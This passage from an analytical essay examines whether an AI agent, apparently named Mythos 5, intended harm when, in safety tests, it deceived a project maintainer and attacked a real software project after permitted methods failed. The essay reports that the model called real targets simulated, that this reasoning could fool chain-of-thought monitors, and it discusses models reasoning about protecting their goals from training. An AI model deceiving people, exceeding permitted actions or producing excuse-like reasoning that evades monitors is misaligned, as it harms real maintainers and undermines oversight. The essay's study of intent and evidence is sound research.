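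Deceiving the maintainer was also a means, so it would count as directly intended. This holds even if the model thought the maintainer was simulated, because it was still trying to make whoever read its messages believe something false.

Nothing in the published findings suggests that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt a real person. It turned to the project only after permitted methods had failed, and doing real damage would not have helped it get the data. If it had aimed to harm someone, learning that the target was real should have made the attack more attractive, but the only reported result is that the attack rate didn't fall.

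Whether Mythos 5 obliquely intended the harm is harder to settle. Under Ashton's definition, harm can count as obliquely intended if the agent thinks it practically certain to follow from success, even if success is unlikely. Malicious code in a real project would almost certainly harm someone, while in a simulated project it would harm nobody. So if x is the harm, a the attack and y its success,

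P(x | a, y) ≈ P(the target is real)

where both probabilities are the agent's own estimates. If Mythos 5 was practically certain that the project was real, it obliquely intended the harm. If it thought there was a 30% chance, it was probably reckless. If it sincerely put the chance near zero, it was at most negligent.

Nobody can observe that estimate directly, and the replays give conflicting evidence about it. The model's answers about harm suggest a high estimate, while its reasoning during the attacks suggests a low one. The model gave those answers after a researcher asked about harm, and the question may have made it consider something it would otherwise have ignored. The answers show that the model could recognise the harm from the summary, but not that it did so without being asked.

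AISI also found that the model wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never wrongly argued that a target was real. An honest reasoner might be expected to make both mistakes, but the second is possible only if some of the targets were simulated. A model that had mostly seen simulations in training might also assume that everything was a simulation, without any bias towards finishing the task. Researchers could test for such a bias by giving the model the same evidence in a task where concluding that the target is simulated offers no advantage. If it then concluded that the target was real, its conclusion during the attack would look like an excuse.

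On the present evidence, Mythos 5 most plausibly caused the harm through recklessness, or something close to the deliberate ignorance that courts sometimes treat as knowledge. It had been told that the target was real, could recognise the danger when asked, and went ahead on a conclusion that the evidence contradicted. The replays cannot support the stronger claim that it knew it was harming a real person.

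XenoSpectrum also reports that attacks were less common when a model recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun. This may help explain why the edited summaries had so little effect, if the summary already committed the agent to the attack. The finding also suggests an experiment like deleting the rover's goal, in which researchers would remove only the attack plan from the summary and see whether the model came up with it again.

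### Stated reasoning as evidence

A language-model agent's chain of thought is its closest equivalent to the stack of intentions in a Gwendolen program, but it is far less reliable. An entry in the stack determines the agent's next step, whereas a sentence in a chain of thought may influence the next action or may justify one that the model was likely to take anyway.

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied how training can produce this second kind of reasoning. Reinforcement learning can give a model habits its developers didn't want, and developers often try to correct them afterwards with instructions. Howe and Carroll found that when the instructions conflicted with the habits, models produced plausible justifications for breaking the instructions and played down the harm. This resembles what AISI saw in Mythos 5, although AISI did not establish that training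 caused it there.

Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. LlamaFirewall, a security system used by Meta, has a component that reads an agent's chain of thought for signs that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. This comes closer to checking motives than anything else in the review by Dantas and colleagues. But if the agent's reasoning describes a real target as simulated, a monitor that relies on that reasoning will classify the activity as harmless. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic acknowledged one of its AI monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

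Reasoning is more convincing evidence when it reveals something the model had no reason to make up. For example, "The target is real, but I will continue" would be much harder to explain away than "The target is simulated, so I can continue", which could be an excuse. An intermediate case would be a language model reasoning, without prompting, that its actions during training would shape future models and that it should therefore act to protect its present goals.

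If nobody had asked the model about its future, the researchers' questions couldn't have prompted it to reason about protecting its goals. But people have written a lot about AI systems that protect their goals, and a model trained on that text might repeat the argument without acting on it. To count the reasoning as evidence of an intention, researchers would need to show that it changes what the model does. For example, they could compare its actions when it believes training will alter future models with its actions when it believes training has ended.

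### Internal representations as evidence

Researchers can also look for goals in the numbers that a network calculates as it runs. They usually do this with a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact from those numbers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that agents' moves in grid mazes became less optimal as the mazes grew. It also used probes to recover a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and its goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map.

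A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the relevant numbers and see whether the behaviour changes too. If they moved the goal in the agent's internal map and the agent headed for the new position, they would have good evidence that the map guided its choices.

The same method might help with the question the July replays left open. Researchers could train a probe on ordinary examples to distinguish situations a model treats as real from those it treats as fictional, then apply it during an attack. If the probe classified the situation as real while the chain of thought described it as simulated, this would support the charge that the model knowingly did harm. But the probe might have learned to detect something else, such as realistic-looking names, and a marked goal in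 a maze is much simpler than a belief about whether a person exists. AISI cautions that written reasoning can't establish what drove the model, and that finding out would require further experiments and more information about the model's training.

### Whether these agents have intentions at all

Some researchers would object to any inquiry into an agent's intentions. Dantas and colleagues describe language models as producing plans through statistical pattern matching over their training data rather than sound logical inference. On this view, the messages to the maintainer only resembled what an attacker would write, and it is a mistake to treat that resemblance as intention.

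However, how a system produces its plans doesn't settle whether it has aims. People often reason badly about how to get what they want, but they still want it. Nowaczyk holds that an agent is more than a predictor because it makes decisions in a loop, observing the results of each action before it chooses the next. An observer would have had reason to expect Mythos 5 to respond to the developer's warning and try again if they assumed it was trying to get its code accepted, but not if they treated each message as a separate piece of imitation. The GPT-4 tests by Ward and colleagues, in which the model stopped hinting once the user had said the required word, support the same point on a smaller scale.

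A stronger objection is that these agents lack the stable beliefs that theories of intention assume. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent that believed both that the target was real and that it was not would believe every statement, because no possible world would fit its beliefs. The rule against knowing harm would then forbid it to intend anything. People hold inconsistent beliefs too, but they can usually notice the conflict and resolve it. Mythos 5 gave one answer when asked about the harm and acted on another when left alone, so an analyst has no obvious way to decide which answer it believed.

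It is also unclear what the intention would belong to. Mythos 5 took no unpermitted actions in 34 of its 43 runs, so the claim that Mythos 5 intends to attack outsiders is too broad. The claim that the agent in one run intended to get its code accepted is easier to defend, because it refers to one continuous effort. But the agent may have relied on written summaries during that effort, and other people can edit those summaries, so part of the intention may lie outside the model.

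In judging a particular run, it seems reasonable to say that an agent intends an outcome when it pursues that outcome through several steps, adapts to obstacles, and would stop if it no longer needed it. This doesn't require the agent to be conscious, just as the rover's stored intentions didn't. Each claim still needs evidence, and it can be clear that an agent intended a means but uncertain what it believed about the resulting harm.

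Although that uncertainty is unresolved, AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in these tests. It holds that test environments must prevent models from causing harm whether or not the models behave as expected.
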